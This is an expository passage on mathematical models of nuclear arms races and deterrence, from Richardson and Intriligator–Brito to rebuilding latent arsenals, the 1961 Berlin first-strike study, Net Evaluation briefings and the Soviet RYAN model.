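Adding a third country can make a stable arms race unstable. If k is 0.15, the forces of any two of these countries would level off, since 0.15 is less than 0.2. But if three of them each react to both of the others, each country's total reaction is 0.30, which is more than 0.2, and all three forces grow without limit.

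Richardson thought that runaway growth could lead to war, though Smith points out that it could equally lead to bankruptcy. The equations can't show which would happen, because they don't model the decision to attack. They also leave out what the weapons can do. In the RAND paper *Some simple models of arms races* (1964), Intriligator tried to account for the strategy and resource limits that such models omit.

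### A model of missile war

Michael Intriligator later joined another economist, Dagobert Brito, in building a model that starts from the war itself. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, review its basic form. Country A has M_A missiles left at any moment and has suffered N_A casualties, and the same goes for B. Two equations describe what happens to A:

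$$\frac{dM_A}{dt} = -\alpha_A M_A - f\,\beta_B\,\alpha_B M_B$$

$$\frac{dN_A}{dt} = v\,(1-\beta_B)\,\alpha_B M_B$$

Here α is the rate at which a country fires its missiles, and β is the share of them that it aims at enemy missiles. A's stock shrinks as A fires missiles and B destroys others. Each missile that B aims at A's missiles destroys f of them, and each one aimed at cities causes v casualties. Two matching equations describe B.

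Each side chooses its targets and rate of fire to get the best result at the end of the war. The best plan involves abrupt switches. A country fires first at missiles and later at cities, and it either fires as fast as it can or holds its missiles in reserve. The 1974 paper adds the time missiles take to arrive, during which the victim may launch, and assumes that the attacker doesn't know which silos are already empty. More silos are empty as the war goes on, so a warhead aimed at a silo is more likely to be wasted. An attacker that fires at both missiles and cities therefore still begins with missiles and switches to cities only once.

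### The map of deterrence

*Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) uses the missile war to divide a graph into regions, with A's missiles on one axis and B's on the other. A simple version needs only f and R, where R is the number of missiles a country must have left to inflict damage that its attacker would find unacceptable.

Suppose A fires everything it has at B's missiles before B can respond. B is left with M_B − fM_A missiles, so B deters A if

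$$M_B \ge f M_A + R$$

and A deters B if

$$M_A \ge f M_B + R$$

When the two forces are equal, both conditions reduce to

$$M \ge \frac{R}{1-f}$$

With R at 200, mutual deterrence starts at 400 missiles each if f is 0.5, 1,000 if f is 0.8, and 2,000 if f is 0.9. If f is 1 or more, as it can be when missiles carry several warheads, mutual deterrence is impossible at any force level, because each side could destroy the other's whole force.

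Two sides can deter each other with unequal forces. If f is 0.5 and A has 1,000 missiles, each side deters the other as long as B has between 700 and 1,600. The range widens as both forces grow, which is why Intriligator and Brito called this region the cone of mutual deterrence.

The full map has a second, lower threshold for each side. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) explains that below this threshold a country sees more to gain than to lose from attacking, while between the two thresholds it is neither firmly deterred nor clearly tempted. The table sets the lower threshold at 100 surviving missiles, with f at 0.5 and R at 200.

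| A's missiles | B's missiles | B has left if A strikes | A has left if B strikes | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 75 | 75 | Both tempted to attack |
| 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | Neither deterred nor tempted |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 850 | Only A tempted |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Mutual deterrence |

In the first row, each side has the reason Schelling gave for fearing a surprise attack. Intriligator and Brito called this part of the map, where forces are small, the region of initiation.

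### Racing into safety and disarming into danger

Intriligator and Brito concluded from the map that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarmament race can lead to war, depending on where each starts and stops. Two countries that build up together from 150 missiles each to 1,000 each become much safer. If they reverse course, they pass back through the middle region and end up where both are tempted to attack. If one builds faster than the other, they may spend years in the situation described in the third row of the table.

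This means Richardson's kind of stability can conflict with Intriligator and Brito's. In the runaway example above, both countries move further into the region of mutual deterrence every year, provided f stays below 1. In the example that settled at 2,000, cutting the grievance term from 200 missiles a year to 30 makes both forces fall gradually from 1,500 towards 300. With f at 0.5, they leave the region of mutual deterrence after about 25 years, although the arms race is still stable by Richardson's test.

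Intriligator and Brito thought that the American–Soviet build-up of the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war. The build-up had also insured against better weapons, which they thought could make a crisis more dangerous. In the simple version, two countries with 400 missiles each lose mutual deterrence once f rises above 0.5, while countries with 2,000 each keep it until f passes 0.9. A missile defence raises R. If each side can stop 100 missiles, mutual deterrence requires 600 missiles each instead of 400 when f is 0.5, and 1,500 instead of 1,000 when f is 0.8.

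The danger can therefore grow even if the number of weapons is frozen. In *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, Rothenberg (1967) examined a proposal to hold American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles at their existing levels. The proposal might still have let both sides improve accuracy and reliability, which would raise f. If each country had 600 missiles, the one attacked would have 300 left after a first strike if f were 0.5, but only 120 if f rose to 0.8. Rothenberg expected the improvements to favour the United States, but thought the Soviet Union would harden and disperse its missiles enough to prevent anything close to a disarming strike.

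Cutting both forces by the same percentage can also affect the two sides differently. Suppose A has 2,000 missiles, B has 1,250 and f is 0.5. B would have 250 left after a first strike, enough to deter A. If both sides cut their forces by 30 percent, B would have only 175 left, too few to deter A. The United States had proposed a 30 percent cut as the first stage of general disarmament. Rothenberg thought it could leave the United States with fewer options and make a strategy of limiting damage by attacking Soviet forces less attractive. Cuts well beyond 30 percent would probably lead the United States to rely on deterrence alone. He also warned that the best mix of weapons for a large force may be a poor one for a smaller force, so the same percentage cut can hurt one side more than the other.

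### How much depends on f and R

The case against disarmament depends on the numbers used to make it. In *Arms Races and War Initiation*, Mayer (1986) built two sets of alternative models with different assumptions about when a country would attack and how a nuclear war would go. Most of them suggested that arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Near-complete disarmament was still hazardous if security meant being able to hurt the enemy, but mutual cuts to moderate levels didn't make war more likely and might make it less likely. In at least one model, mutual deterrence could be impossible.

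The force needed for mutual deterrence is proportional to R, so R matters as much as f. The figure of 200 is only an illustration. If ten surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack, as Rovere believed of ten bombs, mutual deterrence would start at 20 missiles each with f at 0.5, and most disarmament proposals would keep both sides well within the region of mutual deterrence.

The simple version also treats every missile as a target, with submarines as easy to hit as silos, and assumes that the last warhead fired destroys as much as the first. In posture B of the worked case, each missile fired from a silo can destroy eight others, so the formula rules out mutual deterrence. Yet each country has 500 warheads at sea that the other can't find, and with R at 200 these are enough by themselves to deter an attack. Even in posture A, the formula gives the victim 300 surviving warheads after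 an attack with all 1,500, while the drawdown calculation gives 620. For forces with many submarines at sea, the formula greatly overstates the danger of cuts, unless the submarines themselves are cut.

Uncertainty about f makes the edges of the map less clear. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and believes that f is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. An attack would leave the victim with either 500 missiles or 100, so it has an even chance of being too weak to deter. Using the average f of 0.7 hides this risk, because it would leave the victim with 300 missiles, which looks safe. The attacker also has an even chance of facing 500 missiles, so a cautious government would probably hold back. The 1974 model partly answers the charge that the theory ignores uncertainty, because it allows for doubt about which silos are empty. But it uses an average value for f, so it misses this problem.

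### Where the politics went

Another objection is that the map assumes both countries want to attack. Zagare and Kilgour note that each country holds back only because of the harm it would suffer if it attacked. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, compare this assumption with what happened. By Intriligator and Brito's account, the superpowers reached the cone of mutual deterrence around 1974, after a period when neither could deter the other and another when only the stronger side could. They did not go to war in either period.

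Intriligator and Brito argue that the United States didn't want to attack because it was satisfied with the existing order. Kugler and Zagare reply that this can't also explain why the Soviet Union never struck China's small nuclear force during the two countries' bitter split, because if the United States needed to deter the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union was not a satisfied power. They conclude that, on the classical view, the best remaining explanation is luck.

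R may also have been low, if Soviet leaders were unwilling to lose even a few cities. A government that could bear the consequences of attacking may still have no reason to start a war.

Political rivalry may also explain why arms races and wars sometimes occur together. An essay reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021) argues that political rivals often compete in weapons and that wars rarely break out between countries that didn't already see each other as likely enemies. Some wars would then follow arms races even if the weapons had no effect on the decision to fight.

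### Letting governments choose

Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do "if they did not stop to think". In Brito and Intriligator's model, governments do consider costs when they divide national income between weapons and consumption. The 1974 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, their forces have an equilibrium, which is stable if each government responds only to the other's current force. It may be unstable if governments also consider how fast the other is building and plan ahead.

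Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, goes further and lets two states decide, period after period, whether to build another unit of arms and whether to attack. In the simplest version an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Striking first brings no advantage of its own, so the danger comes from a state building in a period when its rival doesn't. Two equal states keep building until one extra unit would no longer be enough to win. That happens at the smallest whole number above

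$$\frac{1}{m-1}$$

If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, each state stops arming after one unit. If the attacker needs two to one, each stops after two units; at 1.5 to one, after three; and at 1.1 to one, after eleven. If any advantage is enough, the states never stop arming.

War can become possible if one side pulls ahead. Suppose m is 1.5 and the states have five units and four. The leader can't win yet, but it could if it built once more and the other didn't. If the weaker state expects the leader to build, it will build too. But then the leader would be wasting its money, so it has no reason to build, and the weaker state doesn't need to either. No fixed plan is safe for both, so each state chooses at random, and there is some risk that only the leader builds and then attacks. That risk is small if building is cheap. But a state would certainly attack if it were far enough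 ahead to win even if its rival built once more.

In a version of the model where the odds of winning change gradually with the balance of arms, equal states sometimes fight at the very start because reaching a stable level of arms would cost more than a war that each has an even chance of winning. This is more likely if the technology favours attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that states are best off when defence is much easier than attack and worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires very heavy armament. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. Similarly, in the simple missile formula, the force needed for deterrence grows without limit as f approaches 1. But a quick nuclear war could still be a catastrophe, so the finding about large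 attacking advantages is much less reassuring for nuclear states.

In *Arms races and proliferation*, Brito and Intriligator later extended their theory to cover negotiation, the timing of crises and the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Do real arms races fit?

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as his equations allow, and he took this as support for the model. The evidence is weak, because spending can also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry and armed forces push it up regardless of what its rivals spend, or if both sides are responding to a third country. Richardson noted that other wars had no arms race before them.

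Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception. Their military spending followed a fairly steady action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appeared to break down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Results also change with the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other variables in the equation, so researchers who keep adjusting these may eventually find whatever they expected.

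Even a good fit would be hard to interpret, because the term a could represent the burden of military spending, the speed at which a country approaches the force it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. Smith compares the equations to supply and demand curves, which economists use to organise their thinking without expecting them to hold exactly. The comparison is a fair defence of using Richardson's model to ask questions, but it gives little reason to trust a forecast of missile numbers ten years ahead.

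Intriligator and Brito's map is even harder to test, because the superpowers never fought each other. Kugler and Zagare propose testing it indirectly by checking whether countries behave differently once they or their opponents have nuclear weapons. If their behaviour changes little, the claim that large arsenals make peace unusually secure becomes harder to believe.

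## Counting forces that can be rebuilt

Arms race models let countries add weapons in peacetime, but the drawdown calculation stops when the last attacking warhead lands, so it leaves out any weapons that either side could rebuild or add afterwards. This is a reasonable shortcut for large arsenals. A first strike in posture B, for example, destroys 960 of the victim's warheads. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) reports that American officials then planned to make at most 80 plutonium cores a year at their new plant in Los Alamos. At that rate, replacing 960 warheads would take 12 years. But if two rivals have few weapons or none, the outcome of a crisis may depend on what each could build in the next few months.

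### Deterrence without weapons

The idea that the ability to build weapons could deter dates back to at least 1946, when an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear plants. Because the authority could not have defended a plant against the country around it, the report proposed spreading the plants among the major countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and be no worse off.

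The writer Jonathan Schell took up the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that governments could safely scrap every nuclear weapon because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make them. Under his proposed agreement, countries could keep regulated preparations for rearming. A government would gain little by cheating, because its rivals would soon have weapons of their own. In Schell's words, which Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Schell also wanted defences against missiles and bombers, but only after a freeze and an abolition agreement, according to The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*. It would be much easier to defend against a few hidden, untested weapons than against thousands.

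Writers disagreed from the start about how quickly a country could rearm. In an October 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, a reader described Schell as hoping that a country could rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of all its weapons.

Zuckerman's objection is weaker if governments keep the parts. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on what he called virtual nuclear arsenals, proposed that nuclear powers partially dismantle all their weapons. They would keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material (the plutonium or uranium that explodes), along with the people and plants needed to reassemble them. They could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A 1993 RAND study had suggested a more cautious version, in which the major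 powers kept a small number of weapons assembled. Two of its authors wanted them to be able to rebuild hundreds more, perhaps up to two thousand, within months.

India and Pakistan had something like virtual arsenals before they tested weapons in 1998. In 1993 the CIA director, James Woolsey, said that both could assemble weapons very quickly, and he saw little difference between a finished weapon and one a few days from completion.

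A single number can't describe a force that can be rebuilt. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argues that the useful answer to whether a country has the bomb is a schedule of how many weapons, and of what yield, it could have by what date. He compares this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answers "not really", but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

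### The race to rebuild

Schelling thought that a world relying on these schedules would be very dangerous. If a major war broke out or seemed likely, every government would have to assume that its rivals had started rebuilding, so it would start too. The first to have weapons again could bomb its rivals' plants while it kept building more, or threaten to bomb them unless inspectors were let in to find and dismantle the plants. Each government could call this self-defence. Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, similarly thought in 1960 that the side in the lead might see itself as performing "a great public service" by stopping the race before a balance of terror returned.

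The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that factories could deter, since only finished weapons can do harm. He also worried that an aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg before its victim had rearmed. The victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to get one city back.

Charles Glaser writes in May's *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus* (2008) that how much a country could gain by breaking out of a disarmament agreement depends on whether both sides can rearm equally fast, how fast they can do it, how soon the other side notices, and whether its plants would survive an attack.

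The timing is easy to work out. Suppose country A needs $T_A$ days to go from deciding to rearm to having a usable weapon, and country B needs $T_B$. B notices D days after A starts, and begins at once. The number of days for which only A is armed is

$$W = D + T_B - T_A$$

If A needs 60 days to build a weapon, B needs 90 and B takes 30 days to notice that A has started, A has its first weapon on day 60 and B has its first on day 120. A is the only armed country for 60 days. If it finishes another weapon every ten days, it will have six before B has one. The table shows how this period changes, and what happens if B breaks the agreement instead.

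| | A's days to first weapon | B's days to first weapon | Days to notice | A's window if A starts | B's window if B starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 60 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal speeds | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Faster detection | 60 | 90 | 5 | 35 | −25 |
| Both changes | 90 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The −25 means A would be armed 25 days before B even though B had started the race. In every row, the two windows add up to twice the detection delay. Matching the rebuilding times therefore removes A's advantage but gives B a window that it didn't have before. Only faster detection reduces the total length of the two windows.

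Slower production also helps. If A took 30 days to build each additional weapon instead of 10, it would have two weapons rather than six by the time B finished its first.

None of this helps much if A has secretly kept some weapons, because A is then already armed and B needs at least 90 days to catch up after finding out. Schelling points out that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Glaser cites an estimate by the arms control specialist Steve Fetter that governments know how much fissile material they have produced only to within about 5 percent. In the mid-1990s, that uncertainty amounted to enough material for about 5,000 American and Russian weapons, 100 British, French or Chinese ones, or five Israeli or Indian ones. Outsiders would probably know less.

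### Attempts to make the race safer

The scientists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz argue that countries could protect the plants by using modern tunnelling to bury them deep underground and spread them out. Ford objects that the whole process has to survive, including the stores of material, missiles, ports and communications, because an attacker can stop it by breaking any one part.

Suppose B needs three sites to rebuild its force, and each of A's weapons has a 0.8 chance of destroying the site it attacks. If the sites are duplicates, each able to rebuild the force alone, A must destroy all three, and three weapons will do that about half the time. If the sites are successive steps in one process, A needs to destroy only one, and three weapons will do that 99 percent of the time. Spreading out the sites therefore helps only if B duplicates the whole process. Accurate conventional missiles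 might also be able to destroy the sites before either side had a nuclear weapon.

Inspection is the best way to shorten the detection delay, but Mazarr conceded that it makes the forces less likely to survive an attack, since inspectors' records would show an attacker where to aim. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, expected crews without recent practice to make more mistakes and cause more accidents. But if crews rehearse, inspectors have to tell a drill from the start of a real build-up.

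To match their rebuilding times, governments would have to coordinate secret weapon designs, factories, missiles and military procedures. Even Russia and the United States start from different positions. In a paper that Ford cites, James Acton and two colleagues note that Russia keeps remanufacturing its warheads, while the United States built its warheads once and maintains them. Russia can therefore probably make many more plutonium cores.

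Others doubt that the winner of a race would attack. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that countries would plan to launch weapons as they reassembled them. Blair expected a race to begin gradually and thought the first forces to return to alert would stabilize the rest of the crisis. Ford replies that Blair's argument counts against virtual arsenals, because it relies on real weapons for stability. He also sees no reason to trust Mazarr's prediction if one side's plants are vulnerable and the other has a temporary monopoly.

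Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argues that Schelling overrates a handful of nuclear weapons, which can destroy cities but are poor at defeating armies. Other countries could also respond to a violation with conventional forces. The damage curve from the worked case gives some support to the point about small arsenals, since six warheads would destroy less than 1 percent of a country's value, though the curve is meant for large arsenals and probably understates the loss of a few major cities. But A only has to stop B's plants, not defeat its army, and six weapons may be enough for that.

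Bollfrass also thinks that only Russia and the United States could hide enough material to matter, which is hard to reconcile with Fetter's figure of 100 weapons for China. He argues more convincingly that governments would not have disarmed unless their relations had improved. Glaser sees this as a reason not to abolish nuclear weapons. If relations were that good, war would already be very unlikely, so abolition would add little safety, and a small dispute could make everyone worry about hidden weapons again. He prefers small forces that can survive an attack, perhaps a few hundred weapons or fewer on each side. A country with such a force has much less to fear from a hidden stockpile or from losing a race to rebuild.

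### How fast a force can grow back

The simplest model of longer-term recovery assumes that a force doubles at regular intervals:

$$N(t) = s \times 2^{t/d}$$

Here s is the number of weapons that survive an attack, d is the doubling time and N(t) is the size of the force after time t. If the force originally had $N_0$ weapons, the time it needs to recover fully is

$$t = d\,\log_2(N_0/s)$$

A force cut to 10 percent of its original size needs 3.3 doublings to recover, and one cut to 1 percent needs about 6.6. Destroying nine-tenths of the survivors therefore delays recovery by only another 3.3 doublings. The doubling time, d, matters much more. Recovery from 1 percent takes about 6.6 years if d is a year, but about 6.6 days if d is a day.

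The last few survivors also matter a great deal under the formula, because growth can restart from just one. In posture B, an attack with two warheads per silo leaves an average of four out of 100 silos intact. If each silo's survival is independent, the chance that none survives is $0.96^{100}$, or less than 2 percent. An attacker facing a force that could copy itself would have to care more about this chance than about the average number of survivors.

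Nuclear weapons don't grow this way because they don't make more nuclear weapons. A plant that can produce 80 cores a year produces no more when the country has 1,000 weapons than when it has 15. Going from 15 weapons to 1,500 at that rate would take more than 18 years, compared with 6.6 if the force doubled annually. A country with dismantled weapons in storage could start much faster, but only until it ran out of parts. It could also build new plants, and output might double for a while, until it ran short of materials, sites or skilled people. (Software that a computer can copy escapes some of these limits.)

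Ford describes how these shortages held up the United States even when it still had thousands of weapons. In 2000 officials began planning to refurbish the W-76 warhead and found that nobody could make one of its materials, codenamed Fogbank, any more. The agency responsible had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Engineers developed a new process, but its product was too pure to work properly. The old process had accidentally added an impurity that improved the material. Engineers did not produce Fogbank that met the standard until 2008, a year after the refurbishment was due to start.

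Plutonium cores took even longer. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made them, closed in 1989 because of contamination. Los Alamos delivered its first replacement core in 2003, but it did not pass the official quality review until 2007. Los Alamos also had little room to expand if the country needed hundreds of cores a year. Skilled staff were also getting older. In the late 1990s, 34 percent of the scientists and engineers in the American weapons complex were over 50, compared with 20 percent nationwide.

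Such delays also undermine attempts to match rebuilding times. Two countries could start with equal schedules but lose their skills at different rates, and they might not discover the difference until a race to rebuild had begun.

### Latent forces in 2025 and 2026

No nuclear power has replaced its weapons with a virtual arsenal, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council are strengthening their forces, as RSIS, a research school in Singapore, noted in June 2026. But some of them also depend on weapons that aren't ready to fire, such as the spare American warheads and the Chinese warheads stored apart from their missiles. The Chinese practice is closer to Mazarr's proposal, though China's warheads are complete. An analyst who counts only deployed weapons would miss both reserves.

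Many other countries could build a nuclear bomb if they chose to. The Nation's *Reaching Zero* cites a State Department figure of about fifty, not counting Japan, which could build one at short notice. Such totals combine countries that would need very different amounts of time. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, warned that an arms race among the United States, Russia and China would give many of these countries more reason to build nuclear weapons.

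A latent nuclear capability can be useful to a country that has no nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reassure Japan about the alliance. Japan's foreign minister then said his country did not need nuclear weapons because of this assurance. Ford calls this "proto-deterrence", a way for an ally to benefit from American fears that it might build a bomb.

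It can also invite an attack. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, although Iran had no known nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The targets were the ones Schelling expected, although the attack differed from the race he described because the attackers had not disarmed and they used conventional bombs. For months afterwards, the agency's inspectors could not verify where the uranium was. The attackers could see which buildings they had hit, but the time Iran would need to build a weapon depended heavily on how much of the uranium it could still use.

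## How leaders have used such numbers

American presidents asked for calculations of this kind decades before Kent's team devised an index, and documents now public show what some of them did with the results. The Soviet record is thinner and comes mostly from intelligence reports and later interviews. No government in the cases below struck, or held back from striking, because a ratio like C1/C2 had crossed a threshold. The numbers did affect war plans and speeches, and in the Soviet case they may have reflected and reinforced real fear.

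### The Berlin study of 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a German peace settlement that would have changed the status of West Berlin, and he set a December deadline. If Soviet forces cut off the city, the United States planned increasingly large ground attacks to reopen the route to it. If those failed, the next step was general nuclear war, for which the United States had one plan, SIOP-62. The full force of about 2,300 aircraft and missiles carried some 3,400 weapons, and planners expected an attack by the full force to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population.

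In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, asked whether a president would really order this because a three-division attack had failed in Germany. He proposed a much smaller first strike aimed only at the weapons that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aim points: 46 at bomber bases, 26 at airfields where bombers would stop on the way to America, and 16 at missile sites. The first wave had to hit the 62 points at bomber bases and missile sites almost simultaneously. About a third of the bombers could each hit two points, so 41 bombers would be enough, or 55 if a quarter failed to get through. They would fly in low and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes.

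Kaysen thought the first raid would probably kill between half a million and a million Soviet citizens. The United States would hold most of its force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities were safe as long as American ones were. The aim was to reduce the American cost of going first (C1), partly by destroying Soviet weapons and partly by giving Soviet leaders a reason not to use the rest.

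He acknowledged that anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet force could survive the raid. Even if only a few megatons fell on American cities, 5 to 13 million people would die, because a handful of large weapons could destroy New York and Chicago. If each of the 62 separate targets had a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 4 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be only 54 percent.

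Kaysen argued that the choice might be between this raid and SIOP-62, rather than between the raid and doing nothing. Kent made the same kind of comparison. The raid looks far better when compared with SIOP-62 than when compared with peace.

He also objected to the planners' idea of winning, which would count the United States as the victor if it lost 30 percent of its people and the Soviet bloc lost 60 percent. In Kent's later cost formula, caring only about the difference in losses means setting λ at 1. The war then has a cost of 0.70 and peace has a cost of 1, so war looks better. With λ at 0.3, the war has a cost of 0.42 and peace has a cost of 0.30.

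*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) reports that on 19 September General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary of the study. The same day, Taylor sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, a list of questions that reflected Kennedy's concerns. He asked whether an attack could spare cities and whether it could leave out China, which SIOP-62 would have hit even if China was not in the war. He also asked whether a limited first strike was feasible and what would happen after a false alarm.

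General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, met Kennedy the next day. He didn't believe the new estimate that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for ICBMs. He also advised that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet targets. The surviving record has no reply from Kennedy to that advice, but Kennedy asked how long Soviet crews needed to launch their missiles. The answer, a week later, was five to ten minutes if the missiles were fuelled and the crews on alert, and up to three hours on routine standby. So a raid spread over 15 minutes might catch crews on standby but not crews on alert, and crews were likely to be on alert in a war over Berlin.

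Lemnitzer tacitly rejected the limited strike in October. He argued that flexible plans needed forces that could survive an attack, since vulnerable forces had to be used quickly. Kennedy was left with SIOP-62, but by Burr's account he was more interested in avoiding nuclear war than in Kaysen's plan, and he was already exchanging private letters with Khrushchev. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later, with Kennedy's approval, the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly emphasized the American second strike, saying that retaliation would make an attack "an act of self-destruction".

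Kaysen noticed another danger that is not included in the force calculations. Under SIOP-62, bombers that took off on a warning would fly for about six hours before reaching their fail-safe point. If the warning proved false, they would have to return and spend about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. Commanders who knew this might refuse to accept that an alarm was false, because turning back would leave the country weaker in the middle of a crisis.

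### The Net Evaluation briefings

On 26 January 1961, before Kaysen wrote, analysts told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that even a U.S. first strike on Soviet forces could not reliably prevent unacceptable damage to the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the briefing.

A small, secret group in the National Security Council, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, estimated the results of a nuclear war for both sides each year. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarises its reports. In 1958 the subcommittee expected 50 million American deaths but still concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States. President Eisenhower thought there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and asked which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. The answer,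 a mix of military and urban targets, became the basis of SIOP-62. Calculation therefore shaped the plan leaders would have had to use in a nuclear war, although no one decided to use it.

Kennedy heard his first such briefing in July 1961. A 1994 article in The American Prospect discussed a memo of that meeting and asked whether the American military had planned a first strike for 1963. The summary that the National Security Archive later obtained describes a Soviet surprise attack that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright. Kennedy said to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," possibly after this briefing.

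The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) came much closer to the calculation of C1 and C2. The subcommittee simulated a war in each year from 1964 to 1968, once with the Soviet Union striking first and once with the United States doing so. The figures for 1964 were:

| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons that hit the United States | 409 | 108 |
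| Their total yield in megatons | 2,584 | 662 |
| American deaths | 93 million | 63 million |
| Soviet deaths | about 140 million | about 140 million |

An American first strike cut the Soviet attack by nearly three-quarters but American deaths by only a third, partly because the damage curve flattens. Another reason is that the Soviet Union used some weapons on American forces when it struck first, but aimed almost entirely at cities and industry when it retaliated.

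The assumptions mostly favoured the side striking first. The subcommittee assumed that the side under attack would not launch its missiles until a weapon had exploded on its territory, and that the United States knew where at least 90 percent of the Soviet ICBM sites were. It also thought Soviet forces unsuited to a controlled response, so in every war it modelled they fired at all their targets from the start. This assumption contradicts Kaysen's hope that Soviet leaders might spare American cities.

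If only deaths are counted, C1/C2 for the United States is 63 divided by 93, or 0.68. For the Soviet Union it is about 1, so the index is also about 0.68. On Kent's test, an American president would have had reason to strike first if he put the chance of a Soviet attack above 68 percent. If the Soviets were going to attack, striking first would have saved 30 million people. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate". He seems to have compared 63 million deaths with peace, the ordinary test that Kent later criticised. He was not in a crisis, so the briefing can't show which comparison he would have made if he had expected an attack within hours.

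The subcommittee also examined missile defences around 23 cities. An attacker could bypass them by exploding 136 ten-megaton warheads on the ground outside the protected areas, and the fallout would kill 47 million people in those cities. A modest shelter programme would have saved about 30 million of them, so in this test shelters did more good than interceptors.

Officials have not always read such results the way the analysts intended. In Kent's RAND memoir, a missile-defence official chose the sinkhole as the goal. This is understandable from the programme's point of view, because that region represents two countries that have each built substantial defences. The story is Kent's own and concerns one official, so it is weak evidence of how the programme as a whole reached its decisions. But it is a warning that the index is useful only to people who care about what it measures.

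### Superiority in the Cuban crisis

By October 1962 the United States had more than 500 bombers and about 200 ICBMs to use against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had about 160 bombers and 38 ICBMs, plus the missiles it was installing in Cuba. If a favourable ratio could make leaders confident, American leaders should have been confident then.

In 1961 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably hit the United States even after an American first strike. When his advisers later discussed what the Cuban missiles added to the threat, Kennedy replied, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." McNamara later said that the government knew it could not carry out a disarming strike and that trying would have led to unacceptable casualties in Europe and America.

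Twenty years later McNamara, Rusk and four other officials wrote that none of them had looked to the nuclear balance for reassurance during the crisis. The United States was then debating whether it needed more nuclear weapons, and their position in that debate may have influenced how they remembered the crisis. Some of Kennedy's advisers did think at the time that superiority should count. But Marc Trachtenberg, the historian whose work on the crisis Powell cites, also found no evidence that Kennedy's group counted missiles and bombers and decided to be tough because of the result.

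American superiority may have mattered more to Soviet leaders than to American ones. Trachtenberg thought that their inferiority strongly affected them, and American commanders raised their nuclear alert to one step below war in ways they knew Soviet intelligence would see. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but he also got a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. He should have got much less if the ratio of forces had decided the outcome.

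### The Soviet RYAN model

The closest thing to a stability index that a government is known to have used in earnest was a Soviet computer model. The KGB was running it by the early 1980s as part of RYAN, a programme named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, the model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it, using about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. Its designers had chosen factors that they thought decisive in the Second World War.

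A Soviet score of 60 to 70 was supposed to be enough to deter a surprise attack. Below 40, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The review also includes a report that the Soviet Union would attack pre-emptively within weeks of the score falling below 40. This report is hard to assess because the rule was never tested, and a source's description of it is weak evidence that the Politburo would have obeyed it.

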